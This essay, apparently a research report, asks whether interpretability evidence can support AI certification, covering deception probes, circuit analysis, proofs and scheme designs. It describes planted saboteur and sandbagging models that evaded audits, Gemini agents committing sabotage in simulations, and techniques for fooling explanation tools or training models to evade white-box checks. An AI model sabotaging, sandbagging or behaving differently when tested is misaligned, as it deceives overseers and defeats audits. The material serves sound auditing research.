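The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but these were lost among thousands of transcripts with milder problems. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, which took human judgement but no new kind of access to the model.

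The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide their behaviour, and they list hidden and test-aware sabotage as future work. The experiment supports Anthropic's claim that its audits would catch a model that sabotaged it openly, but it does not cover the kind of model for which Casper and colleagues most want white-box access.

### Deception probes and false alarms

Probes have the best published figures of any interpretability method for catching deception. The UK blue team modelled its probes on work that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Seth and Sankarapu report that probes of this kind caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also report that the probability of a probe scoring a random deceptive answer above a random honest one was between 0.96 and 0.999, where guessing would give 0.5.

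These figures look strong enough for an audit, but their value depends on how common deception is. Suppose that 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 97% of those. The probability that a flagged answer really is deceptive is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.97}{0.0001 \times 0.97 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0096,$$

or about 1%. Among a million answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 97 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest answers, so about 99% of its alarms are false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

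The auditor also could not detect the deception from the total number of alarms. Even if the auditor knew that the probe flags exactly 1% of honest answers on average, the number of false alarms would typically vary by chance by about 100 in either direction, enough to hide the 97 real alarms.

In practice she doesn't know the false-positive rate that precisely, because it depends on what honest answers look like. A harmless habit, such as Baobab's double negatives, can set off a probe. If a model's style raised the rate from 1% to 2%, it would add about 10,000 alarms, a hundred times as many as the deceptive answers would cause.

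The probe could still save a lot of work. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check an answer, reading all the flagged ones would take her about 840 hours, compared with more than 83,000 for the full million. She would miss only three of the 100 deceptive answers if she could recognise deception when she read it, but that would be hard if the probe was used because the answers look innocent.

The probe's flags are much more likely to be correct when deception is common. If a sandbagging model gave deceptive answers to 300 of the 1,000 questions on a test, the probe would flag about 291 of them and only 7 of the 700 honest answers. An auditor investigating one suspicious test can therefore learn more from a probe than a company that monitors every answer its model gives. Both uses depend on the probe working as well on the new model as it did in the original experiment, and with Oak it did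 not.

### What developers learn from their own models

Developers can apply all these methods to their own models before release. Anthropic used its auditing agents on Claude 4 in 2025, and the conversational agent found behaviours that the system card describes. One was a "spiritual bliss" state that some of the model's conversations drifted into. The agent found this behaviour, which nobody had planted, by talking to the model.

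In 2026, Anthropic used internal analysis to estimate how often Claude Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested. The estimate affects how much to trust the behavioural tests, but it does not show whether the model has a hidden objective.

Outsiders can't recompute the published percentage without the activations, the transcripts and the exact method. They also can't tell from the percentage whether Anthropic would have judged the model differently without it. The two groups that built AuditBench and the UK game released their models, so other researchers with enough computing power can repeat the analysis.

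Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) is an automated audit that tests whether AI agents commit sabotage. In 17 simulated situations that gave Gemini models an incentive for sabotage, the models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. The researchers attribute many of these cases to "overeagerness", which led the models to role-play or pursue their goals too far. Evidence from inside the model would be especially useful for distinguishing overeagerness from malice, since either might lead an agent to delete the same file.

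### From planted to natural behaviour

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know what an audit should find. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can say whether she missed something. Taylor and colleagues knew that the model Cedar was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, so they could show that a careful team had cleared it by mistake.

Some planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes only a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. Simple interpretability techniques can sometimes reveal what the training documents were about. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely through the network. If so, these experiments overstate the usefulness of white-box tools in particular, which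 makes the tools' modest results in AuditBench more discouraging.

Other planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones. The UK red team trained Cedar to underperform automatically, so the model never had to reason about when to do it. A model that sandbagged without such training might have to work out which tests matter and how badly to do on them, and an auditor might read this reasoning in its chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues also think such a model might have a clearer internal representation of its own deception, which a probe could catch more easily. But it might also resist the fine-tuning that exposed Cedar.

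The way a hidden behaviour is planted in a model can matter as much as the auditor's tools. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stricter training, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. On the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring hidden behaviour would resemble more, so a certifier cannot treat any of these success rates as the probability that an audit would find one.

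A certifier learns more from a method's failure to find a planted behaviour than from its success. If the method misses the behaviour under reasonable conditions, she has a concrete reason not to treat its negative results as evidence that a model is clean. Black-box prompting failed this way with Cedar, and probes failed with Oak. A success is harder to generalise to natural behaviour, because the method may have picked up traces that only deliberate training leaves.

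## Is interpretability evidence reliable enough to certify against?

Most interpretability evidence is not yet reliable enough to certify against. A certificate should not depend on which competent assessor did the work, but analysts using the same tool to look for a circuit in the same model can reach contradictory conclusions. Probes are easier to repeat, though a probe that works on one model may fail on another. Mathematical proofs based on a model's mechanism would meet a certifier's needs, but so far they cover only tiny models.

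### What a certifiable criterion needs

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009), numbered 17007, is a guide for people who write requirements that others will assess. It recommends requirements precise enough for everyone to interpret the same way. Requirements should describe results, with limiting values where relevant, and any interested party should be able to carry out any test method. Different parties assessing the same object should get comparable results. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), keeps comparability as one of its five principles.

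In the 2018 edition of their drafting rules, ISO and IEC allow their committees to include only requirements that someone can verify objectively. They ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, so an ISO committee would have trouble using the EU AI Act's "sufficiently transparent" as a requirement. A committee also may not specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify it in a reasonably short time, even if the manufacturer offers a guarantee.

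A certifiable criterion therefore needs a clear requirement, a repeatable method, a pass mark, and agreement between competent assessors. The lender's limit on approval rates can meet all four: "On 5,000 applications drawn at random from last year's, the gap between men and women shall not exceed two percentage points." Two auditors who draw separate samples will get slightly different gaps, but they can calculate how large a difference to expect by chance.

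A requirement such as "The lender shall identify the circuit responsible for refusals" doesn't specify how much of the network's behaviour the circuit has to reproduce or how the lender should look for it. An auditor who finds a different circuit has no basis for deciding whose is right. A scheme owner could add a method and a threshold, but would still need to know whether competent assessors agree when they use them. The list of limitations in TS 6254 deals largely with how people misread explanations and doesn't answer that question.

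### One model, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how far such analyses agree, using GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name, here Anna. It has 156 components joined by 32,491 connections, and each analysis selects some of these connections as the circuit.

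An analyst has to make several choices to find a circuit. Mahale varied seven, taking every option from a published implementation:

- the objective that guides the search
- the way of switching off a connection to see what it does
- the altered sentences that serve as a comparison
- the measure of how well a circuit performs
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
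- the random seed, which selects the prompts

These options gave 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 analyses produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV, the EU AI Act's list of technical documentation. The main version of the statement gives the part of the model where the behaviour mostly occurs (early, middle or late layers) and the type of circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed), so nine statements are possible. Mahale published the program and registered the decision rules before the main run, which left less room to choose the rule that gave the most striking result.

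### The flip rate and the filability rule

The flip rate is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements. If $N$ analyses produce a statement, and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

The modal share is the fraction of analyses that give the most common statement. Mahale calls evidence "filable" if the modal share reaches a required level. Mahale tested levels of 80%, 90% and 95%.

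Suppose ten analysts study the lender's network. Six conclude that missed payments drive most refusals, three say debts, and one says postcode. The flip rate is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0}{10 \times 9} = 1 - \frac{36}{90} = 0.6.$$

The modal share is also 0.6, so the evidence fails even the most lenient requirement of 0.8.

The flip rate in Mahale's study was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of analyses, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in late layers. A provider could file either of these contradictory statements and cite more than 2,000 analyses that support it.

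Mahale also wrote a simpler version of the statement for the person affected by a decision, based on which part of the input mattered most. Its coarsest form had only two possible results, yet pairs of analyses still differed 39.5% of the time.

The filability rule is easy for a certifier to apply, but analysts can still disagree often after a pass. If 80% of analyses gave one statement and 20% gave another, two analysts would disagree roughly a third of the time. With a 95% to 5% split, they would disagree just under a tenth of the time. The rule also counts only analyses that produce a statement. If the 8,279 analyses without a circuit were included, the most common statement's share would fall below 20%.

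### How much of the disagreement is avoidable

Fixing a single choice, as a certifier might, did not solve the problem. Fixing the most influential one, the measure of a circuit's performance, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4%. Fixing any other left it above 70%.

Circuit size explained more of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the average flip rate fell to 27.1%. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but at each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed on the full statement.

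The agreement among large circuits is not very informative, because Mahale's random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also all led to the same statement. They did so because they touched every component of the model. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, across the whole range of sizes, the discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%. This shows that circuit discovery picks up information about the model. But the advantage came from circuits with 200 connections or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits agreed with one another more often than the discovered ones.

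Other researchers have reported circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation. To test whether the analyses had described one mechanism in different ways, Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right and found that the circuits were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples. This is roughly what chance would produce, since two unrelated circuits that are each right 73% of the time would match on about 61%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.015.

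A better objection is that some of these circuits were poor explanations. The smallest got only about 51% of examples right, and a third of all the statements came from circuits with just 10 connections. A careful analyst might reject such a circuit even if the settings that produced it were defensible. A certifier could set a minimum accuracy, which would probably remove some of the disagreement. That might not be enough, because more than half of the pairs with 1,000 or 2,000 connections also disagreed.

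The study has one author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m, another small language model, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Results for larger models could be better or worse. The study also tested only circuit discovery, and a statement about layers is cruder than any claim a provider would want to rely on. The 73.2% figure therefore does not apply to interpretability in general. Still, a provider that submits a circuit as evidence should now be expected to show that other analysts would find a similar one.

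### Several explanations can fit the same network

Better methods might settle the disagreement if one analyst were right and the others wrong. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation of a neural network. They used the statistical concept of identifiability, in which a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix a unique value for it.

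They used networks small enough for a computer to check every circuit. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed "exclusive or", returning 1 if exactly one of its inputs was 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both procedures give the right answer for all four input combinations, so the outputs can't show which one the network uses.

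Examining the network's internals did not settle which procedure it used. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations, or ways of assigning logical steps to its neurons, that were consistent with the activations. The researchers then took two candidate procedures and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They changed values inside the network and checked whether the output changed as expected under each procedure. Both procedures passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

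The median number of circuit interpretations grew with network size, from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for large models that do many things, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks. The researchers acknowledge that these are toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

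One reply is that a certifier may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an auditor who wants to predict how the lender's network will score new applicants can use any explanation that predicts well. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as people state what the explanation is for.

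The reply doesn't help with claims that something is absent. Suppose two explanations fit the lender's network equally well, but only one contains a stand-in for ethnicity. The lender would file the other one. The auditor could confirm that it fits, but this wouldn't show that the network has no stand-in. She would have to rule one out in every explanation that fits, which may be possible with six hidden neurons but not with two million parameters.

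Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because simplicity did not single one out in the experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring analysts to justify every part of the network their explanation leaves out.

### Tests by intervention and fixed protocols

Peer-reviewed research has had similar problems. Lan and colleagues describe two studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because they used different methods. A certifier relying on either of the first two studies would not have learned of the problem from peer review.

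Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop auditing guidelines on an open platform and revise them as evidence accumulates. Their early examples include:

- Test the explanation on altered inputs and on data that played no part in finding it.
- Report results for random samples, including failures, and not only for favourable examples.
- Apply the method to a random model or to scrambled labels, and check that the explanation gets worse.
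- Intervene in the network to check that the component in question affects the output.

Intervening on a network can provide much better evidence than observing it. Suppose the lender's network gives an applicant a risk of 9.1% with a missed payment on file and 6.8% without it. The analyst reruns the network without the missed payment, but copies in one unit's activation from the run with it. If the score rises to 8.5%, that unit has restored 1.7 of the 2.3 points, or about 74%. This is good evidence that the unit passes on the effect of missed payments. If the analyst had only noticed that the unit is active whenever a missed payment is on file, she wouldn't know whether the unit affects the score.

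The results of interventions also depend on the analyst's choices. Lan and colleagues warn that badly chosen inputs can push a network into states that don't occur in normal use, and that a different measure of the output can change which component seems most important. Nor did interventions distinguish between the two procedures that Méloux and colleagues tested. An explanation that fails a sound intervention test is probably wrong, but several incompatible explanations may pass.

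A standards committee could go further and fix every choice in the analysis. Two analysts who follow identical instructions on identical data should then find the same circuit, which would bring the flip rate close to zero. But they might agree only because the instructions determined the result, so the committee would also need evidence that the circuit predicts something a certifier cares about, such as the network's errors on new applicants. Engineers have this kind of evidence for hardness tests on steel. The number a test gives depends on the shape of the tip and the force applied, but it is useful because it helps predict how the steel will wear.

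Interpretability evidence is not yet reliable enough to certify against. Lan and colleagues call their own examples high-level and think nobody should trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. Barez and colleagues report that other researchers have also called for falsifiable and reproducible claims, and they propose a common framework for evaluating them.

### When the audited company supplies the explanation

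A company under audit has an incentive to choose a flattering explanation, while an honest analyst may choose an unreliable one by accident. The company's simplest method is to run many analyses and file the most flattering. In Mahale's study, 642 of the 7,561 analyses placed the behaviour mainly in the middle layers. A provider that preferred this result could file one of those analyses with its published settings, and an auditor who saw only that analysis would find nothing wrong with it.

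A company can also improve an explanation's scores without improving the explanation. Mahale cites research in which two common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rose even though the model's predictions and the explanations stayed the same. Just over half of Mahale's usable analyses relied on comprehensiveness.

A more elaborate method is to build a model that behaves differently when an explanation tool is testing it. Many post-hoc tools feed the model altered inputs, some of which look nothing like real ones. The lender's tool might change "years in the present job" to 30 for an applicant aged 24. A dishonest lender could add a component that recognises such impossible applications and scores them without using postcode, while still counting postcode against real applicants. The tool would then report that postcode has no influence. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks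 on LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc tools.

Repeating the analysis would not protect against this attack, because the auditor would get the same false result every time. She would do better to choose the inputs herself and keep them secret until the test. Pairs of real applications that differ in little except postcode would be hard for the network to detect as a test. To prevent selective filing, she could require the lender to give her its analysis plan before it sees any results.

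A company could also train its model to evade white-box methods, a tactic the rules of the UK sandbagging game did not allow. To rule this out, an auditor would have to check how the company trained the model.

### Validating a probe

Probes are closer to an ordinary test method. A scheme owner can specify the training data, have the auditor test the probe on cases outside that data, and set limits on missed detections and false alarms. Two auditors who apply the same probe to the same activations will get the same scores.

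The test may have to be large. In the earlier example of rare deception, a useful probe needed a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. To support a rate that low, the auditor would need about 30,000 independent honest answers with no false alarms. A computer can score these quickly, but somebody has to know that the answers are honest.

Testing on unseen cases shows only that the probe works on cases of the same kind, such as instructed lies. Lan and colleagues recommend following a probe with interventions, because the probe may detect something that merely accompanies deception.

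A certifier could accept the claim "This probe separates honest answers from instructed lies in this model, with at most 1% false alarms," but the test behind that claim would not support "This model does not deceive its users."

### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

With a mathematical proof, an assessor would not have to trust anyone's interpretation of the model. For example, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, might have to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer could establish its accuracy by trying all $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible inputs. With ten numbers there would be about $10^{18}$ inputs, far too many to try.

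Knowing how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose an analyst finds that the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. She can measure how strongly the model favours the larger of two numbers by checking all 4,096 pairs, then check the copying step for each of the 64 numbers. These results give her a minimum accuracy that holds for every input, and a computer can verify each step. The guaranteed minimum will often be lower than the true accuracy because she has to assume the worst case wherever she doesn't calculate the exact result.

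If the analyst has misunderstood the model, the proof will fail or guarantee too little to be useful. If the proof succeeds, its guarantee holds even if another explanation might also have worked. Any two assessors who check the proof correctly will agree. The proof also covers every possible input, which a statistical test cannot do.

Proofs of this kind exist for single-layer transformers that perform toy tasks like this one. Even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers. A larger model has more interacting parts, and the small errors the proof allows for in each part can add up until the guarantee is useless.

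A proof also needs an exact statement to prove, such as "a higher income never raises the predicted risk if all other inputs stay the same", which a refused applicant might care about. There is no agreed mathematical definition of "has no hidden objective", so a proof could not yet support that claim even for a small model.

### What a certifier could accept from each method

| Method | Would two assessors get the same result? | Main way it fails | What a certifier could accept now |
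|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | Yes | The model may become too large to read | The model's reasons for each decision |
| Post-hoc explanation | Usually, if the scheme fixes the tool and its settings | The company can select a flattering result or build a model that fools the tool | The measured effect of named inputs on realistic cases that the auditor chose |
| Probe | Yes, with the same probe and data | It may not work on other models or on natural behaviour | Error rates for a stated model and kind of case |
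| Sparse autoencoder | Not reliably if each trains a new one | Features can change between training runs or miss cases of the concept they seem to represent | Suggestions for further tests |
| Circuit | Often not, in Mahale's study | Several incompatible circuits can fit | The effect of a named component, shown by intervention |
| Proof from a mechanism | Yes | It has reached only tiny models and exactly defined properties | The proven bound |

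How reliable a sparse autoencoder needs to be depends on how its features are used. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the problems with sparse autoencoders, so two auditors who each trained one could get different features. When the AuditBench agent used features to choose its questions, a misleading feature would have wasted only a few questions, because the agent could check its guess by talking to the model. If a certifier cited the same feature as grounds for passing or failing a model, the certificate would include the feature's error.

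## Should certification require interpretability, and how would an optional component work?

On present evidence, certification should not require interpretability of every AI system, but a scheme can reasonably require it for some claims. Supporters of the main positions disagree less than they seem to, because they have different systems in mind, from credit models to frontier language models. An optional component would let methods develop before they become compulsory. It would need rules against filing only favorable results, and certificates that list what the auditor did not examine.

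### Use a readable model where one performs as well

Rudin (2018) takes the strictest position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, and any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation tool agrees with the model on 90% of cases, the user can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10%.

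Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A three-rule model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. COMPAS also gives staff more chances to make mistakes because it needs more information. If they enter 1% of the 130 answers wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$).

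An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules. It searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules},$$

where $\lambda$ is the accuracy a developer would give up to have one rule fewer. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a fourth rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. CORELS can prove that no other list scores better on the training data, which would interest a certifier. A lender that says "we looked for a readable model and found none as good" could then support part of that statement with a proof, though only for this one type of model.

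Rudin considers two possible rules. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require a company that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The main difficulty with the first rule is deciding what "equally" means. If the lender's network misclassifies 11.0% of borrowers and a points table misclassifies 11.3%, somebody has to decide whether that difference matters. The second rule avoids this problem because the banks that buy the loans can see both figures and judge for themselves. A lender could still deliberately build a poor table to make its network look good. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, and an auditor could check by building her own table.

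Neither rule would constrain large language models much, because no readable model can write software or summarise contracts nearly as well. The first rule would not apply. Rudin herself warns that too broad a mandate could drive companies away from useful work.

### Test the results and be wary of explanations

Supporters of the second position argue that good results matter more than a known mechanism. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) sets out this view before criticising it: clinical trials are the proper way to judge a medical tool, medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands, and explainability comes second. A convincing theory can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed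 removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations can help people understand a model in general but not judge an individual patient's case, where a doctor has to rely on intuition to decide whether the explanation makes sense (as reported by Cinà and colleagues). *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of AI tools that support clinical decisions, mentions experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. If so, requiring explanations could make a device less safe.

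This argument is about doctors, but an auditor can look at thousands of cases and test a suspicion before acting on it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems and catch their flaws.

Trials are limited because they cover only the conditions in which researchers ran them. Cinà and colleagues note that trials are also slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. They see no need to choose between thorough testing and explainability. Developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial.

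Some models trained to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatics in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to choose which patients to send home could have killed some of them. Developers who can read the model can see the asthma rule and question it. Supporters of trials can rightly reply that the prediction was accurate for patients under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision without testing that decision. But reading the model exposes the problem earlier and at less risk to patients.

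### Ask for internal evidence when the claim needs it

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't support claims such as the absence of a hidden objective. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence is too weak to support the claim.

They want laws to state what behavioural tests can establish, and to set different standards of proof for claims that a model lacks some property and for claims that tests can settle. They also want outside evaluators to add evidence from inside the model to the voluntary tests they already run before its release.

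They answer five objections:

- Better tests and well-argued safety cases could be enough, as in aviation. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits what an aircraft can do, while frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.
- Interpretability is too immature to use. They reply that this is why their proposal is voluntary.
- Internal evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence, and look more scientific. They call this the strongest objection.
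- Auditors need better access, and the type of evidence is a side issue. They reply that voluntary access has so far produced almost entirely behavioural evidence.
- Developers should control what a model can do, whatever its objectives. They reply that control limits the harm from a bad model but does not show whether the model is bad, so the two approaches belong together.

They answer the third objection by proposing to combine three kinds of internal evidence, so that nobody relies on only one. Agreement among three methods is reassuring only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If a developer trained its model to look good to one method, the others might be affected too. They also accept that the methods may fail, and think lawmakers should ask developers to prove less if that happens. This second answer is good because it doesn't depend on the methods working.

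### Build the model so that auditors can read it

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to design for interpretability from the start. The features they want include separate modules that auditors can inspect, a limit on how many concepts each unit represents, and permanent records of the model's internal states, which they call audit hooks. Certifiers could rerun standard interventions on each new version, insurers could study the circuits that matter for safety, and buyers could write these features into contracts.

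Designing models to be interpretable would avoid having to analyse networks that weren't built for it. But a certifier can only assess models that exist, and Sengupta and colleagues do not present a competitive general-purpose model designed this way. They accept that the constraints reduce raw capacity somewhat and that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't exist at scale. They also warn that auditors could be misled by "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny. They suggest starting with pilot audits on medium-sized open models.

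In 2025, three researchers called interpretability a requirement for systems that people can audit and trust. Two of them proposed a voluntary pilot in 2026, in the paper behind the third position. The later position fits the evidence better.

### Where the positions really disagree

| Position | Systems its supporters have in mind | Purpose of the evidence | What a certifier would do |
|---|---|---|---|
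| Rudin | Models that score people from a table of facts | To give true reasons and find errors | Check whether a readable model performs as well |
| Ghassemi and colleagues | Tools that advise on individual patients | To show that the tool helps patients | Rely on thorough validation |
| Seth and Sankarapu | Frontier language models | To support absence claims | Accept internal evidence from a voluntary pilot |
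| Sengupta and colleagues | Future models with built-in audit features | To inform auditors, insurers and buyers | Test the built-in features |

A scheme owner could consistently take the first position for credit models, the second for most medical devices and the third for frontier models, but some of the disagreements are about facts.

Whether to require interpretability depends partly on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms' performance on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. She had not found a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model, but she was writing in 2018, mostly about problems with well-structured data. Cinà and colleagues accept that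 readable models sometimes perform worse. For a credit model, the lender can measure the difference by building both a readable and an opaque version.

Another question is whether explanations help the people who use them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together, which conflicts with the evidence that explanations hide errors. Both could be true, but for different kinds of data. Cinà and colleagues point out that when a tool highlights part of a scan, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised the kidney she sees there. If it highlights a patient's glucose level, she can judge whether that makes sense. A manufacturer can test whether explanations help by giving two groups of doctors the same predictions and only one group the explanations.

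The third question is whether internal methods can produce evidence that different analysts would agree on. So far, circuit analysis has done badly on this, and probes have done somewhat better.

### What happens when interpretability is optional

An optional component can change as the methods improve, whereas a committee may need years to change a requirement. Lan and colleagues want guidelines for interpretability research to stay open to revision, so that the field doesn't fix its assumptions too early. They would set only minimum requirements, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. One standard they use as an example to follow comes from biology, and specifies what researchers must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat them. An interpretability component could also begin by requiring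 developers to report certain information, without requiring a particular method.

The first danger is that applicants will file only their favorable results. Suppose the lender's network contains a stand-in for ethnicity, and each reasonable analysis has a 10% chance of missing it. If the lender runs ten analyses and they err independently, its chance of getting at least one clean result is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A scheme can stop the lender from filing only that result by requiring an analysis plan in advance and publishing every result, including failures and withdrawn applications.

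Buyers may also misread the mark. A bank that sees "interpretability assessed" on a certificate may believe somebody understands the network, even if the auditor tested only the refusal letters. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, marks requirements as mandatory or optional. When some requirements are optional, two companies can hold the same certificate after different assessments, so a buyer needs a list of the optional requirements the auditor checked.

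Finally, companies might not apply. Seth and Sankarapu examined the publications of four outside evaluators of frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. All four work under voluntary agreements with developers, and the UK institute alone assessed more than 30 models in 2024 and 2025. None of them routinely publishes reproducible evidence from model internals that supports a specific safety claim. Voluntary access has grown quickly without producing much interpretability evidence, although nobody had offered these developers a certificate for it.

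Companies with the least to hide may be the most likely to take part. Australia and New Zealand introduced the Health Star Rating for packaged food as a voluntary label in 2014, and manufacturers used it more often on products that scored well. A voluntary label can still work if buyers draw conclusions from its absence. If nine of ten lenders held an interpretability certificate, a bank would ask the tenth why it did not, but the bank would learn nothing about the other nine if only one held it. A large buyer could speed up adoption by requiring the certificate in its contracts, though this would make the component less optional for its suppliers.

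### Four designs

A scheme owner could build the component in several ways:

| Design | Example of a rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement triggered by a claim | "A developer that claims its model has no hidden objective shall supply internal evidence." | Evidence matches the claim | A developer can avoid it by leaving out the claim |
| Graded levels | "Level 2 requires a tested explanation tool, and Level 3 a tested probe." | Easy to compare and to write into a contract | Puts unlike methods on one scale |
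| Separate module | "An applicant for the interpretability module shall meet every requirement in it." | Buyers see who holds it | Few may apply |
| Duty to give access | "The developer shall let the auditor run analyses on the weights and activations." | Fixes no method | Results depend on the auditor |

The claim-triggered design applies the principle that "explanation claims should match the evidence", from a 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*. The editorial treats faithful explanations, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties, so evidence of one doesn't establish another. Nobody can currently supply enough evidence for "no hidden objective", so a certifier would have to refuse that claim. The refusal would be useful, but the developer might then make the claim only in its advertising, so the scheme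 should also forbid certificate holders from advertising safety claims that the certifier has refused.

IEEE 7001 and the AI Assurance Levels use graded levels. Such levels work if each one includes everything below it, but interpretability methods don't build on each other like this. A points table needs no probe because anyone can read it, yet in the example it could stay at Level 2 for lack of one. Some buyers would also assume a higher level means a safer model.

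A separate module is the simplest design to add to an existing scheme. It can have its own certificate, expiry date and accredited assessors. If a method turns out to be unreliable, the scheme owner can withdraw the module without affecting the basic certificate. But this design depends more on take-up than the others do.

A duty to give access lets the auditor choose the method. It would also cover fine-tuning, which helped the UK auditors more than interpretability did in the sandbagging game. But the result would depend on the auditor's methods and skill, and the duty creates the greatest security risk.

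The basic scheme should probably require interpretability evidence only when a developer makes a claim that calls for it, and require the developer to give assessors access whenever it claims that a model lacks some property. A separate module could cover narrower claims that assessors can already test. Certification levels can wait until there is evidence that one method is better than another.

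### The proposed pilot, item by item

Seth and Sankarapu describe a pilot that resembles such a module. It has six parts, numbered P1 to P6.

Under P1, a claim must take the form "the model reliably does X in context Y", and the verifier must be able to decide whether the model did X on test cases that she controls. P1's example is a model that refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. General statements such as "the model is safe" are out of scope.

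P2 requires three kinds of internal evidence in addition to the usual refusal rates. The developer supplies a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt should trigger the behaviour. It identifies the components the behaviour depends on (the circuit) by changing their activations and showing that refusals fall. It compares the model before and after safety training to show that the probe's signal or the circuit emerged during that training.

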